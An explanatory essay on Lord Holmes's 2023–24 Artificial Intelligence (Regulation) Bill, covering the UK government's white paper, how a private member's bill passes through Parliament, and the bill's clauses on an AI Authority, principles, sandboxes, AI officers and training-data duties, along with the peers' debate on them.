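# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, 2023–24

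## British AI policy in 2023 and how a private member's bill becomes law

Chris Holmes, a Conservative who sits in the House of Lords as Lord Holmes of Richmond, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill on 22 November 2023. It was a private member's bill because Holmes belonged to Parliament but was not a minister. Its nine clauses would have created an AI Authority to coordinate the country's existing regulators, written principles for AI into law, and put duties on businesses that develop, deploy or use AI. The Lords passed it on 10 May 2024 against the government's advice. In Hansard's *Third Reading* (2024), the official record of that day, Holmes thanks the Labour and Liberal Democrat front benches for supporting the bill's principles. The bill had gone no further when Parliament closed for a general election two weeks later, so it lapsed, as unfinished private members'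 bills always do when a session ends.

Holmes came to AI policy through committee work. UK Parliament's *Lord Holmes of Richmond* lists earlier careers as a Paralympic swimmer, a solicitor and a director at the body that organised the London 2012 Games. According to UK Parliament's record of his memberships, he sat on the Lords committee on digital skills in 2014–15 and the Artificial Intelligence Committee in 2017–18, and later on committees for democracy and digital technologies and for science and technology. The AI committee concluded in April 2018 that Britain was well placed to lead the world in AI, with ethics at the centre.

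Six years on, Holmes thought the country was wasting that position. In an essay on his website, he called the government's light-touch approach "well intentioned but wrong". Ministers wanted to wait until they understood the risks better, but he doubted that the public was comfortable with letting risks mature before any law dealt with them. He also asked whether waiting made Britain more likely to have to align with rules made elsewhere, such as the European Union's AI Act and the American president's executive orders, instead of designing its own. In Computer Weekly's interview *Lord Holmes*, he said people were already losing out because of AI decisions in recruitment and higher education, often without knowing that AI was involved.

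Holmes wanted regulators to coordinate their work on AI. When he introduced the bill, he wrote that if each regulator dealt with AI alone, the result would probably be piecemeal and nobody would be looking for the gaps (Holmes, 2023). He also did not want an "outsized, do-it-all, regulator". He wanted the public to be consulted because he thought people would not take up a technology they distrust. He answered the fear that legislation would choke off investment by arguing that investors like to know the rules. He cited "all the lessons from history" to *Computer Weekly*, which is weak evidence, but he also pointed to Britain's regulatory sandbox for financial technology, in which firms test new products on real customers, on a small scale and under supervision. He said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied it.

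### The policy he was answering

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had set out the government's plans on 29 March 2023 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal statement of policy. Ministers decided against a legal definition of AI and instead described it by two traits, adaptivity and autonomy. Systems are adaptive in that they learn patterns from data that people often cannot make out, and some are autonomous enough to make decisions without a person's continuing control. Together, these traits make it hard to explain an outcome or say who should be held responsible for it.

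Five principles followed. AI systems should work reliably and securely, and those responsible for them should keep checking for risks (safety, security and robustness). People should be able to learn when and why an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that fits the risk, how the system reaches its decisions (appropriate transparency and explainability). AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes (fairness). Responsibility for a system should be clear throughout its life (accountability and governance). People harmed by an AI decision should be able to contest it where appropriate (contestability and redress).

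The principles were not law. The department issued them to existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, and expected the regulators to apply them with their existing powers and resources. It illustrated the plan with an imaginary firm, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job applicants and might discriminate against groups that employers have rarely picked in the past. The department would encourage the equality and data-protection regulators to write joint guidance with the inspectorate for employment agencies, on matters such as how to test for bias and how a candidate can challenge a result. This would give responsible firms guidance to follow but leave rejected candidates in roughly the same position as before. The Equality Act 2010 would still forbid discrimination, but the department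 said explicitly that its approach created no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage".

Ministers held back from early legislation because they thought it would burden businesses and quickly become outdated. They also thought that the risk of an AI system depends on its use, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. In their view, the regulators in each field already understood these differences. They argued that a new regulator for all AI would cause confusion and probably conflict with these existing bodies.

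The department acknowledged that businesses had complained of a patchwork of rules, that some regulators had little expertise in AI, and that some worried they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles. It therefore expected to legislate, "when parliamentary time allows", for a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had taken each principle into account, but could still conclude that its sector needed no action. Ministers said they would drop the idea if the voluntary version worked.

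The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a central function, a team that would "coordinate, oversee, and evaluate" the framework, as the department later put it. The team would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, look for risks that fell between regulators, monitor new developments, support sandboxes, inform businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. It would initially sit within government. Holmes's bill gave many of these tasks to its proposed AI Authority. The government and Holmes both wanted the regulators to be coordinated, but they disagreed over whether Parliament should require it by law.

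On 31 August 2023 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. The committee welcomed the white paper as a first effort but warned that AI was moving faster than the policy. It wanted a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for a new session of Parliament.

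At the start of November the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the launch of an AI Safety Institute, as The Independent reported. The institute was a research body that tested advanced AI models and had no regulatory powers. The King's Speech on 7 November did not include an AI bill. Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the committee, called this disappointing in a statement published by WiredGov as *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023). He said the new session was the last chance for significant legislation before the election, and that by 2025 it might be too late for the British approach to become the international standard.

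The committee can hardly be counted as a supporter of the bill Holmes then proposed. Clark had described a short bill to update existing regulators' powers, built around the due-regard duty that ministers had themselves suggested. According to WiredGov, the committee broadly agreed with leaving AI to those regulators. Holmes shared the committee's impatience, but his bill went much further and would have created a new public body and placed direct duties on business.

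### How a private member's bill goes through Parliament

At the start of each session, the Lords hold a ballot for up to 25 private members' bills, which their sponsors then introduce two a day in the order of the draw. An early place helps because the Lords set aside no fixed time for these bills, and sponsors have to negotiate a date for every stage. The 2023 draw was on 9 November, two days after the King's Speech, and Holmes came sixth, according to UK Parliament's *Lords private members' bills ballot 2023* (2023). The draw used only the bills' titles, and peers would not see the text of a bill until after its introduction.

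The stages that follow are much the same as for a government bill, and the House of Lords describes them in the *Public bills* chapter of its guide to procedure. First reading is a formality in which the sponsor reads out the bill's long title and the House agrees without debate. At second reading, normally at least two weekends later, peers debate the general principles and a minister gives the government's view. At committee stage, a fortnight or more after that, peers go through the bill clause by clause and can propose amendments. They can return to points still in dispute at report stage.

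A bill can skip both of those stages. If nobody has tabled an amendment and nobody wishes to speak on a clause, the sponsor may ask the House to discharge the order of commitment, which cancels the instruction to send the bill to a committee. A single objection prevents this. Otherwise, the bill goes straight to third reading, where any last amendments come before the final motion "That this bill do now pass". The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) explains that peers rarely force a vote on a private member's bill at second reading and do not generally block one by prolonging debate. A bill can therefore get through the whole House without a vote and without anyone having examined its wording line by line. Its passage is then decent evidence that peers were content to send the idea on, but it does little to show that the text would have worked as law.

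The Commons claim control over taxes and public spending, so when a Lords bill might cost money, the clerks add a "privilege amendment" at third reading, without anyone reading it aloud. This sentence at the end of the bill says that nothing in the Act "shall impose any charge on the people or on public funds". It is plainly untrue of a bill that sets up a new public body, but it is meant to be temporary. If the Commons want to pass the bill, they delete the sentence and so make the spending their own decision.

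Once a private member's bill has passed the Lords, it needs an MP to adopt it, and most fail at this stage. The Commons sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for private members' bills, about 65 hours. Twenty MPs chosen by ballot get priority on the first seven Fridays, and bills from the Lords tend to arrive late and join the back of the queue. Speeches have no time limit, so one or two opponents can keep talking until the sitting ends at 2.30pm. Supporters can end the debate only if 100 MPs vote to do so, on a day when most are in their constituencies. After 2.30pm a bill can still advance without debate, but a single MP can stop it by objecting. The Hansard Society notes that the objection often comes from the government.

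Ministers can also block a bill more quietly by withholding a money resolution. A bill that involves public spending needs one before an MPs' committee can consider its clauses, and only the government can propose it. If a Lords bill's main object is spending, only the government can take it forward in the Commons. A bill to create a new authority with paid staff is therefore unlikely to pass if ministers oppose it.

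According to the Hansard Society's table, members of the Lords introduced 246 private members' bills in the sessions from 2010 to 2017, of which three became law. MPs who had won places in the Commons ballot introduced 120, of which 36 became law. Private members' bills also have less time to pass, because they cannot carry over from one session into the next, as government bills sometimes can.

Holmes put his bill's chance of reaching the statute book at "slim but still a chance". Members usually introduce such bills to draw attention to an issue, gather support and influence the government's own legislation, according to *What is a Private Members' bill?* (Smart, 2022). Occasionally a bill influences government legislation quickly. In June 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope blocked a bill against "upskirting", the taking of photographs under people's clothes, and the government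 then took up the measure as its own. Holmes similarly said he had drafted his bill to engage fellow parliamentarians and the government with ideas and "concrete steps". He had already proposed some of those ideas as amendments to a financial services bill. While his own bill was waiting, he tabled another amendment to a consumer bill, though he did not expect ministers to accept it.

### Regulations and framework bills

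An Act of Parliament often gives a minister power to fill in the detail later through regulations, which are as binding as the Act itself. For example, an Act could require large companies to report on their use of AI and let a minister decide what counts as large. The minister could then set the threshold, and later change it, without a new Act.

Parliament keeps some control over this, and the Act sets how much. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must vote to approve regulations. Under the negative procedure, regulations stand unless one House votes to annul them, usually within 40 days. Members normally cannot change the wording under either procedure. They can only accept or reject the regulations as a whole, and they very rarely reject them.

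A framework bill sets only an outline and leaves most of the substance to regulations. This approach is attractive for a subject like AI because ministers can revise regulations as the technology changes. The objection is that members vote on the outline before anyone can tell them what the law will require, and can no longer amend it when they find out. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee examines nearly every bill for powers to make regulations and reports on them to the House.

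Backbench peers also have a practical temptation to leave the detail of a bill to ministers, because they have no department of lawyers and specialists to work it out. Holmes's bill was largely a framework bill. Had it passed, a minister would have had to fill in the detail, and the ministers responsible in 2023 had just decided not to legislate.

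## The AI Authority, its principles and the powers left to ministers

Clause 1 of the official text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, would have required the Secretary of State to make regulations creating the AI Authority, but set no deadline. The Authority would have had 11 functions. It would ensure that relevant regulators "take account of AI" and that their approaches matched, support sandboxes, and keep British rules compatible with those abroad. It would look for gaps in regulators' responsibilities and coordinate a review of existing law on matters such as product safety, privacy and consumer protection. It would also monitor AI risks across the economy, scan for new developments, and assess whether the whole framework was working and supporting innovation. It would accredit independent auditors of AI systems and educate businesses and the public.

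Holmes took much of this from the government's white paper. Six of the 11 functions follow the government's list for its central function almost word for word. His main additions were the auditors and the review of existing law. He told peers that the Authority would "not be much bigger in scope" than the team ministers were already setting up.

The AI Authority would have had few powers. No clause let it license AI systems, investigate companies, impose fines or give orders to the regulators it was supposed to align. If the financial and data-protection regulators gave a bank contradictory advice about its software, the Authority would have had a duty to align their approaches but no stated means of doing so except persuasion. Whittaker, in *AI Regulations for the UK?*, a commentary for the law firm Burges Salmon, points out that the bill also did not define "take account". Ministers could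 have used regulations to add offences and penalties later, but the bill did not require them to.

The bill also had no special rules for the most powerful AI models, although these had been the main concern at Bletchley Park three weeks before Holmes introduced it. It set no threshold separating a laboratory training one of these models from a shop using software to forecast its stock. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, raised the most powerful models at second reading on 22 March 2024, in the debate reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). He cited a joint statement by Western and Chinese researchers, who wanted governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability.

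### Fourteen principles and a duty to have regard to them

Clause 2 lists 14 principles, the first five of which come from the white paper. Holmes added three about businesses, which should be open about their AI, test it thoroughly and transparently, and comply with the law. He added five more about AI systems, which should comply with equality law, be inclusive by design, meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and generate data that others can find, access, combine and reuse. They should also be designed to avoid unlawful discrimination and, as far as reasonably practicable, to avoid perpetuating discrimination already present in the data. The fourteenth principle is that any burden on a person or an activity should be proportionate to its benefits, considering the risk, the cost and Britain's international competitiveness.

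Some of these principles added little, because businesses already had to obey data-protection law. Holmes seems to have adapted the principle on burdens from the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which uses much the same words to require financial regulators to weigh restrictions against their expected benefits. The principle about poorer people went further than existing law, since the Equality Act does not prohibit discrimination on grounds of income or class. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's rights online, supported the bill but wanted the principles to cover children's development and workers' rights too.

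The principles would have bound only the Authority, which would have had to "have regard" to them. Such a duty, like the due-regard duty in the white paper, does not dictate the decision. Nearly all British regulators already have a similar duty towards the UK Government's *Regulators' Code*, which sets out how they should treat the businesses they regulate. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK new Regulators' Code now in force* (2014) explains that a regulator may depart from a provision of the code if the evidence shows that something else outweighs it. The regulator should then record its decision and its reasons.

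A company that released an untested AI system would therefore have broken no duty under clause 2. The Authority would have had to bear the principle of thorough testing in mind in its own work, such as accrediting auditors. In this respect the bill was weaker than the white paper's proposal, which would have placed the duty on the regulators themselves. The Authority would have had to monitor how the principles were being implemented, but no clause required any regulator to implement them. The bill did put the white paper's principles "on a statutory footing", as Holmes told peers, but it gave them very little legal force.

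### What would have counted as AI

Clause 7 defines AI as technology that makes it possible to program or train devices or software to do three things: take in their surroundings through data, interpret that data by automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and produce "recommendations, predictions or decisions". All three must serve "a specific objective". A second subsection adds generative AI, which it describes as "deep or large language models" that can produce text and other material.

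The bill's main definition matches, word for word, the one in *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), regulations that specify which company takeovers the buyer must report to the government. Those regulations also define "cognitive abilities" as reasoning, perception, communication, learning, planning, problem solving, abstract thinking, decision-making or organisation, but Holmes's bill left this second definition out.

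A spam filter that has learned from examples of junk mail almost certainly meets the definition. It takes in messages, sorts them roughly as a person would, and decides which to block. The UK Government's guidance on the takeover rules in the *National Security and Investment Act* gives "threat detection and classification" as an example of AI in cyber security, which is close to what a spam filter does. A filter that blocks any message containing a listed word is a more doubtful case, but the definition covers "programming" as well as training, so its owner could not be sure that it falls outside.

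It is harder to say whether the definition covers a statistical credit score. Suppose a lender takes an applicant's income, missed payments and years at the same address, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The score predicts whether the applicant will repay, so it meets the prediction part of the definition. The lender could argue that a sum does not perceive an environment or approximate a cognitive ability. The applicant could reply that the score replaces a loan officer's judgement, and would have a much better case if the bill had kept "decision-making" in a list of cognitive abilities. Holmes described being turned down for a loan as one of his three examples of AI harm to peers, so he would presumably have wanted the score covered.

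The bill's definition of AI clearly covers a chatbot built on a large language model, because the second subsection names such models, but it may not cover an image generator. Pictures are not obviously recommendations, predictions or decisions. Many image generators are also not language models, so they count as generative AI only if "deep" can be read separately from "language models" to mean deep-learning models in general. Peers assumed that the bill covered them. Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher with a background in the visual arts, welcomed the bill largely because of what image generators were doing to artists.

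The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses a definition of an AI system that would have avoided this problem because it lists "content" among a system's outputs. Chris Holmes's announcement of the bill, *Private Members' Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, describes his definition as broadly aligned with the OECD's. Whittaker considers the two different, and the difference could have mattered for image generators.

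Holmes said he had drawn the definition "deliberately broadly" and invited debate on it. A broad definition is workable in the takeover rules because they apply only to AI for identification or tracking, advanced robotics or cyber security. His bill had no such limit and put duties on any business that used AI. Even with that limit, the takeover rules covered too much. According to Mishcon de Reya's *National Security and Investment Act* (2026), the government confirmed in March 2026 that it would narrow the AI activities they cover, as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary notifications.

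### What ministers could have rewritten

In its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (14 December 2023), the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee called the bill a framework bill and noted that it did not define "relevant regulators". The committee also drew the House's attention to ministers' "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the Bill". Clause 1 gave the Authority 11 functions, but ministers could rewrite them by regulations or dissolve the Authority. They could also rewrite the 14 principles in clause 2 and the "elaborate definition" of a regulatory sandbox in clause 3.

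It did not recommend a particular change, and it made allowance for backbenchers having no official help with drafting. But the finding is damaging to a bill meant to make ministers do something they did not want to do. A reluctant Secretary of State could have put off creating the Authority, since the bill set no deadline. He or she could also have created it, consulted whoever seemed "appropriate", and asked Parliament to approve its closure.

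Under clause 8, Parliament would have had to vote to approve any regulations about the Authority or the principles, and any that created offences or required people to pay fees, penalties or fines. The clause set no maximum for the penalties. All other regulations came under the negative procedure, including those changing the description of a sandbox and those setting most of the detail of the duties on business.

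Clause 4 would have inserted a line into the Companies Act 2006 about reporting a company's use of AI and the name and activities of its AI officer. Clause 4(3) would have let ministers amend that line by regulations under the negative procedure, so a minister could have removed the officer's name from company reports without needing a vote. If the same regulations had introduced a fine for inaccurate reports, the affirmative procedure would have applied. Lawyers call a power to amend an Act by regulations a Henry VIII power, and the Lords usually examine such powers closely. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee did not mention this one, perhaps because it covered only words that the bill itself would have added.

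The bill gave ministers no power to change its definition of AI. The definition was the part of the bill that new technology was most likely to make outdated, but it was one of the few parts that only a new Act could have updated.

Holmes also overstated the role of the devolved legislatures. He told peers that regulations creating offences and fines "would have to go through" the Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly. Clause 8(5) only required ministers to formally present ("lay") regulations to the legislature of each nation they applied to before making them. It did not provide for a vote, so the legislatures could not have stopped the regulations.

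Clause 9 would have extended the bill to the whole United Kingdom and brought it into force on the day it became law. Little would have changed immediately, because most of the duties depended on regulations that did not yet exist. The exception was a new reference to AI officers in the Companies Act, which would have taken effect before any business was required to have one.

### The argument over a central authority

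The case for the Authority started from gaps between regulators. Holmes asked peers where people should go when an AI system wrongly rejects their job application, and he credited the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, with identifying such gaps. UKTN's *UK AI regulation has 'significant gaps'* (2023) reports that the institute found gaps in recruitment, policing and parts of the private sector. In a later statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) added the administration of tax and benefits, where the government was developing AI services and no dedicated regulator would be accountable for the results.

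Lord Young of Cookham, a Conservative, found similar confusion in schools. England has a department for education, an inspectorate, an exams regulator and a regulator for universities, but he could not tell which of them was looking at AI that marks homework. He had searched the government's papers for a list of all the country's regulators but found none. He wanted the gap analysis to survive even if the rest of the bill failed.

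The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had accepted in 2023 that some AI risks might not clearly belong to any regulator, although it thought not every new risk needed a regulatory response. Recruitment is a less clear example of a gap than Holmes suggested, because equality and data-protection law both apply to it and each has a regulator. Still, a rejected applicant may struggle to get help from either regulator. The Authority would not have taken up the applicant's complaint, but it could have reported that no existing body was well placed to handle it. The institute had proposed an AI ombudsman to respond to people affected by AI, but Holmes did not include one in the bill.

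Baroness Stowell, the Conservative chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told Holmes that she could not support his bill because she disagreed with the concept of an AI authority. She wanted existing regulators to have the powers and skills to hold technology firms to account in their own sectors. She also feared that extensive rules would protect the large firms already in the market, which can afford to comply with them. The second objection is serious, but it applies more to the regulations ministers might have written under the bill than to the Authority, which could not make rules.

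Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative technology minister, thought the government already had the right approach. He pointed to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the regulators for communications, data protection, finance and competition work together. But he also complained that there were so many AI bodies that nobody could tell which was responsible for what. He thought ministers could sort this out without legislation.

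The forum is a weak answer to gaps in regulation. It had four members, while the UK had around 90 regulators, according to Insurance Business' *UK regulatory system needs urgent reform, says House of Lords*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had written that the forum was not designed for all the tasks of the central function. Regulators cannot extend their own legal remits, however well they cooperate. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, said that expertise was scarce and that a regulator with too much on its agenda would produce something "fairly dilute and feeble".

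His point can also count against the Authority, as Lord Davies of Brixton showed when he asked which regulators were "relevant". Davies, a Labour peer, called the term "a bit of a catch-all" and was particularly concerned about finance and mental health. Holmes conceded that he was making the word do "quite heavy lifting". He meant all the economic regulators and every other regulator in a sector where people develop, deploy or use AI. By 2024 that definition covered nearly every regulator. Holmes then asked the minister for a full list of regulators, so he seems not to have had one.

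Viscount Camrose, the minister who replied to the debate, said a non-statutory central function was the "most appropriate and proportionate mechanism" for coordinating regulators for the moment. The government would first watch how regulators applied the principles and review their powers. Part of the central function was already operating, and a new steering committee would guide coordination among regulators. Camrose accepted that there might later be a case for moving the function out of central government, a possibility the white paper had also left open.

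Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, had already argued that an independent regulator should do the task openly, rather than "a small body within a ministry". He wanted simple, consistent rules for all markets, because he thought complexity was making regulation unworkable and frightening innovators away. He saw nothing wrong with self-regulation if it was effective and independent, and he believed the bill's simplicity made this possible.

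Independence is the strongest reason to put the Authority outside a ministry. Government departments use AI themselves, and a team inside one department is poorly placed to report that another's benefits software lacks proper oversight. But the bill would not have secured this independence, because it had no provisions on who would run the Authority, how long they would serve or how it would be funded, and a minister could have rewritten its functions or proposed to abolish it. The Authority would still have depended on ministers' goodwill, although it would have had a firmer legal basis than Camrose's team.

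The Ada Lovelace Institute described the government's approach as "all eyes, no hands", arguing that ministers had equipped themselves to spot AI risks but lacked the powers and resources to prevent harm or respond to it. It compared the £10 million that the government had promised regulators with the hundreds of millions a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. Several peers repeated the phrase, and Holmes added a Yorkshire saying, "see all, hear all, do nowt". The criticism is fair to make of the government's central function, but it applies nearly as well to Holmes's Authority. Most of the Authority's 11 functions involved watching, reviewing or advising, and any powers to intervene would have had to come from later regulations.

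Other peers objected to the Authority's design. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, did not believe a single authority could manage AI. He thought this one would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources" to oversee regulators, monitor risks, work on international compatibility and encourage innovation at once. He was probably right about the resources, but most of these tasks were also on the government's list for its central function, so his objection applied to that too.

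Baroness Moyo, a Conservative economist, supported the bill but thought it gave more weight to avoiding risk than to encouraging innovation and investment. She feared that an AI authority would come to treat innovation as a "distant or secondary objective". The bill did more to support innovation than she suggested, through sandboxes, help for new products and a principle on burdens and competitiveness. Her concern about culture is harder to dismiss, because clause 1 did not rank the Authority's functions. Staff who expected blame for accidents, and little credit for products that reached the market, would have had good reason to put caution first.

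Fairfax wanted much more, calling for a "dedicated, unitary, high-expertise and very well-funded" AI regulator, and he applauded the bill as a move in that direction. Holmes had repeated that he did not want a do-it-all regulator, and Thomas had warned that people would "recoil in horror" from another regulator like those for financial markets and pensions. All three could support clause 1 because it left much of the Authority's form to ministers.

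## Sandboxes, AI officers, labelling and public engagement

Businesses and the public would have noticed clauses 3 to 6 more than the rest of the bill. Clause 3, on sandboxes, and clause 6, on public engagement, would have given duties to the AI Authority. Clause 4, on AI officers, and clause 5, on training data, labels and audits, would have required the Secretary of State to make regulations after consulting the Authority. No business would have had to appoint an officer or label a product until ministers had created the Authority and made those regulations.

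### Regulatory sandboxes

Clause 3 would have required the Authority to work with relevant regulators to build regulatory sandboxes for AI. It describes a sandbox as an arrangement by one or more regulators that lets businesses test new ideas in the market with real consumers. Sandboxes would have been open to firms that have a regulator's authorisation, firms that need it, and technology firms that work with UK firms "doing regulated activities". They would have helped participants choose safeguards for consumers. Each test would have needed a clear objective and a small scale, and firms testing a regulated activity would have needed authorisation or registration before they started.

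Holmes took the model from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened its sandbox in 2016. The FCA's original proposal, *Regulatory sandbox*, used automated financial advice as an example. A firm could offer its software's advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each recommendation before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how people used the software and how its algorithm compared with human judgement, and the review would protect customers from the software's worst mistakes. The ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* counts only 23 sandboxes worldwide on the FCA's model, fewer than half the number Holmes gave, although its definition of a copy may be stricter.

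The bill's definition still reads like a rule for finance. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, a page for applicants, invites the same three groups of firms. These groups cover most of the financial technology industry but fit other fields badly. For example, a company that sells homework-marking software to schools needs no authorisation from a regulator, and schools are hardly firms doing regulated activities, so the definition did not guarantee that company a place. Regulators could have admitted it anyway, and ministers could have changed the definition, but the sandboxes would have suited AI best in sectors that already had a strong regulator.

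Peers generally liked the idea of sandboxes. Lord Kirkhope of Harrogate, a Conservative, praised them as a way to refine new technology without the pressures of a full launch. The Bishop of Worcester, who supported the bill's ambitions, asked why taxpayers should pay for them when the companies developing AI were so rich. Clause 8 would have allowed, but not required, ministers to pass the cost to industry by setting fees in regulations.

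Viscount Camrose, the minister, also praised sandboxes, but he offered peers an advice service instead. The four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) would run an AI and Digital Hub for firms whose products fell under at least two of them. According to Hansard, Camrose told the Lords at third reading that the hub had opened on 22 April 2024 with up to £2 million of government money. A firm building a chatbot for borrowers could ask how financial and data-protection rules applied to it. The advice was free but not binding, and the firm still had to test the chatbot on customers without a regulator's supervision.

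The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the hub received 30 applications in its pilot year, gave full answers to nine firms and partly helped another 11. It aimed to answer within eight weeks but took between 93 and 169 days. Including set-up, marketing and evaluation, the pilot cost £1,269,248, or about £63,000 for each firm it helped. Participants told independent evaluators that they understood their obligations better, and one company made Britain a priority market after receiving advice. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is thin because there were so few participants.

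Part of the delay arose because the regulators had different procedures for approving advice. Every regulator involved in a case had to approve the answer, and they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. This supports Holmes's complaint about coordination, since the delay occurred even though these four regulators already had a forum, a budget and a project board that met every fortnight. It also counts against clause 3, which only told the Authority to "collaborate" with regulators.

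The DRCF did not make the pilot permanent. In October 2025 it launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, which takes one subject at a time and began with AI systems that can act without a direct human prompt. By April 2026 the DRCF had asked for written views and held a webinar, policy sessions and two roundtables (DRCF, 2026). The new hub is useful for learning about a technology, but it is even less like a sandbox than the first hub.

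The government's AI Growth Lab has since brought its policy closer to clause 3. A minister's written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a sandbox covering the whole economy, in which firms would deploy AI products in live markets under close supervision. An advisory version for legal services came first, in June 2026. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* specifies that legal requirements "will remain the same" for participants. A month later, in the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), ministers said they would seek powers to suspend or modify laws that obstruct a test. Holmes's bill gave nobody that power, so its sandbox would not have let a firm sell a product that existing law prevented it from selling.

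### AI officers

Under clause 4, regulations would have required "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" to have a designated AI officer. The officer would have had to ensure that the business used AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way and, "so far as reasonably practicable", that the data it used in AI was unbiased. Because that qualification applied only to the data, an officer who took every sensible precaution would still have breached the duty about use if the software turned out to be biased.

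Baroness Kidron had raised the need for such officers several times in the House. She told peers that the head of the International Association of Privacy Professionals had made an "enormously compelling case" to her that the world would need hundreds of thousands of AI professionals, with standards to work to, and that Britain was well placed to train them. The association has an obvious interest in that forecast. The bill did little to create such a profession, because it set no qualifications for AI officers. It also did not protect them from dismissal, which might matter to an officer who had to tell an employer to stop using a profitable system.

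Camrose thought it was too soon to require AI officers, even at companies developing the most capable systems. He accepted that those companies might eventually need binding rules on accountability, but wanted to understand the risks and possible remedies first. For most uses of AI, he said, the requirement could quickly become burdensome "in a way that is disproportionate to risk". Clause 4 had no exemption for small firms, so it would have applied even to a plumber who used a chatbot to write price quotations.

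Holmes had tried to answer this objection when he opened the debate. He asked peers to think of the officer "not as a person but as a role", which need not be full-time at a start-up, and said the requirement must be subject to the principle of proportionality. But that principle is in clause 2, which binds only the Authority, while clause 4 instructs the Secretary of State. The Authority would have had to consider proportionality when ministers consulted it, and ministers could then have ignored its advice.

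Even a minister who agreed with Holmes would have had trouble exempting a business such as a plumber's, because clause 4 required regulations covering any business and gave no clear power to make exceptions. Clause 4(3) let ministers amend "the duties in subsection (1)", which might have allowed an exemption, but the phrase could also have meant only the officer's two duties. Holmes wanted a light requirement, and Camrose was right that the bill did not provide one. A threshold based on the size of the business or the risk of the system would have met much of Camrose's objection.

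Clause 4 would also have added AI to what companies report under the *Companies Act 2006*. Few businesses would have had to report anything, because Holmes put the new words into section 414C(7), which applies only "in the case of a quoted company". He nevertheless described these reporting requirements as "well understood by any business". The *Guidance on the Strategic Report Appendix II and Appendix III*, from the FRC, Britain's accounting regulator, defines a quoted company as one whose shares are on the UK's official list, officially listed in a European Economic Area state, or traded on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. A large private company could have used AI throughout its business without mentioning it in its annual report.

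Quoted companies could also have left out some information about AI. Section 414C(7) requires information only "to the extent necessary" for understanding the company's business. A retailer that used AI to screen job applicants might reasonably have decided that shareholders could understand its business without knowing this. A company that leaves out information about the environment, its employees or social issues must say so. Holmes did not add AI to that list, so a company could have omitted both its use of AI and its AI officer without saying so.

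### Training data, labels and audits

Regulations under clause 5 would have required people who train AI to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and to assure it that they had informed consent to use this material and were complying with copyright law. Suppliers of products or services involving AI would have had to give customers warnings, labels and a chance to refuse in advance. Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would have had to let accredited auditors examine their processes and systems.

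This clause contains a drafting mistake. It opens with "any person involved in training AI must" and then lists all these duties underneath, including those of suppliers and businesses that may never have trained any AI. The result is ungrammatical, and Holmes surely meant the later duties to stand on their own. Clause 1 uses the same numbering when it refers to the auditors, so this was not a printer's error. The wording would have given a shop that sold somebody else's chatbot grounds to argue that it had trained no AI and so did not have to label the product, though a court would probably have looked to the clause's obvious purpose.

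Holmes had met 25 organisations representing people in the creative industries, and told peers that they wanted to take part in AI "in a consented, negotiated, paid-for manner". He cited Dan Guthrie of the Alliance for Intellectual Property, who found it extraordinary that companies worth trillions took creative work without permission or payment while fiercely defending their own intellectual property. Holmes said the Bill would change that.

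Lord Freyberg gave the fullest account of the problem for artists. He cited a list, leaked in January 2024, of more than 16,000 artists whose work had allegedly helped to train the image generator Midjourney. He also cited a survey of 1,000 artists and their representatives by DACS, an artists' copyright society to which he belongs. It found that 74% were concerned about their own work being used in training, 89% wanted more regulation of AI, and two-thirds said that ethical and legal worries stood in the way of using AI in their own work. DACS exists to defend artists' copyright, and its survey measured concern rather than lost income. Still, the two-thirds figure counts against the view that leaving the law unclear helps innovation. One artist had to remove the AI component from a work because a large online platform did not want the legal risk.

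Baroness Stowell, who opposed the bill because of its AI Authority, agreed with Freyberg about copyright. She saw "a clear case for government action now" and thought ministers should update the law. Some AI companies had begun to pay publishers for their material, but she considered these deals small steps. She also complained that the government had abandoned talks led by its Intellectual Property Office without replacing them with anything more ambitious. Camrose replied only that an update on copyright would come soon.

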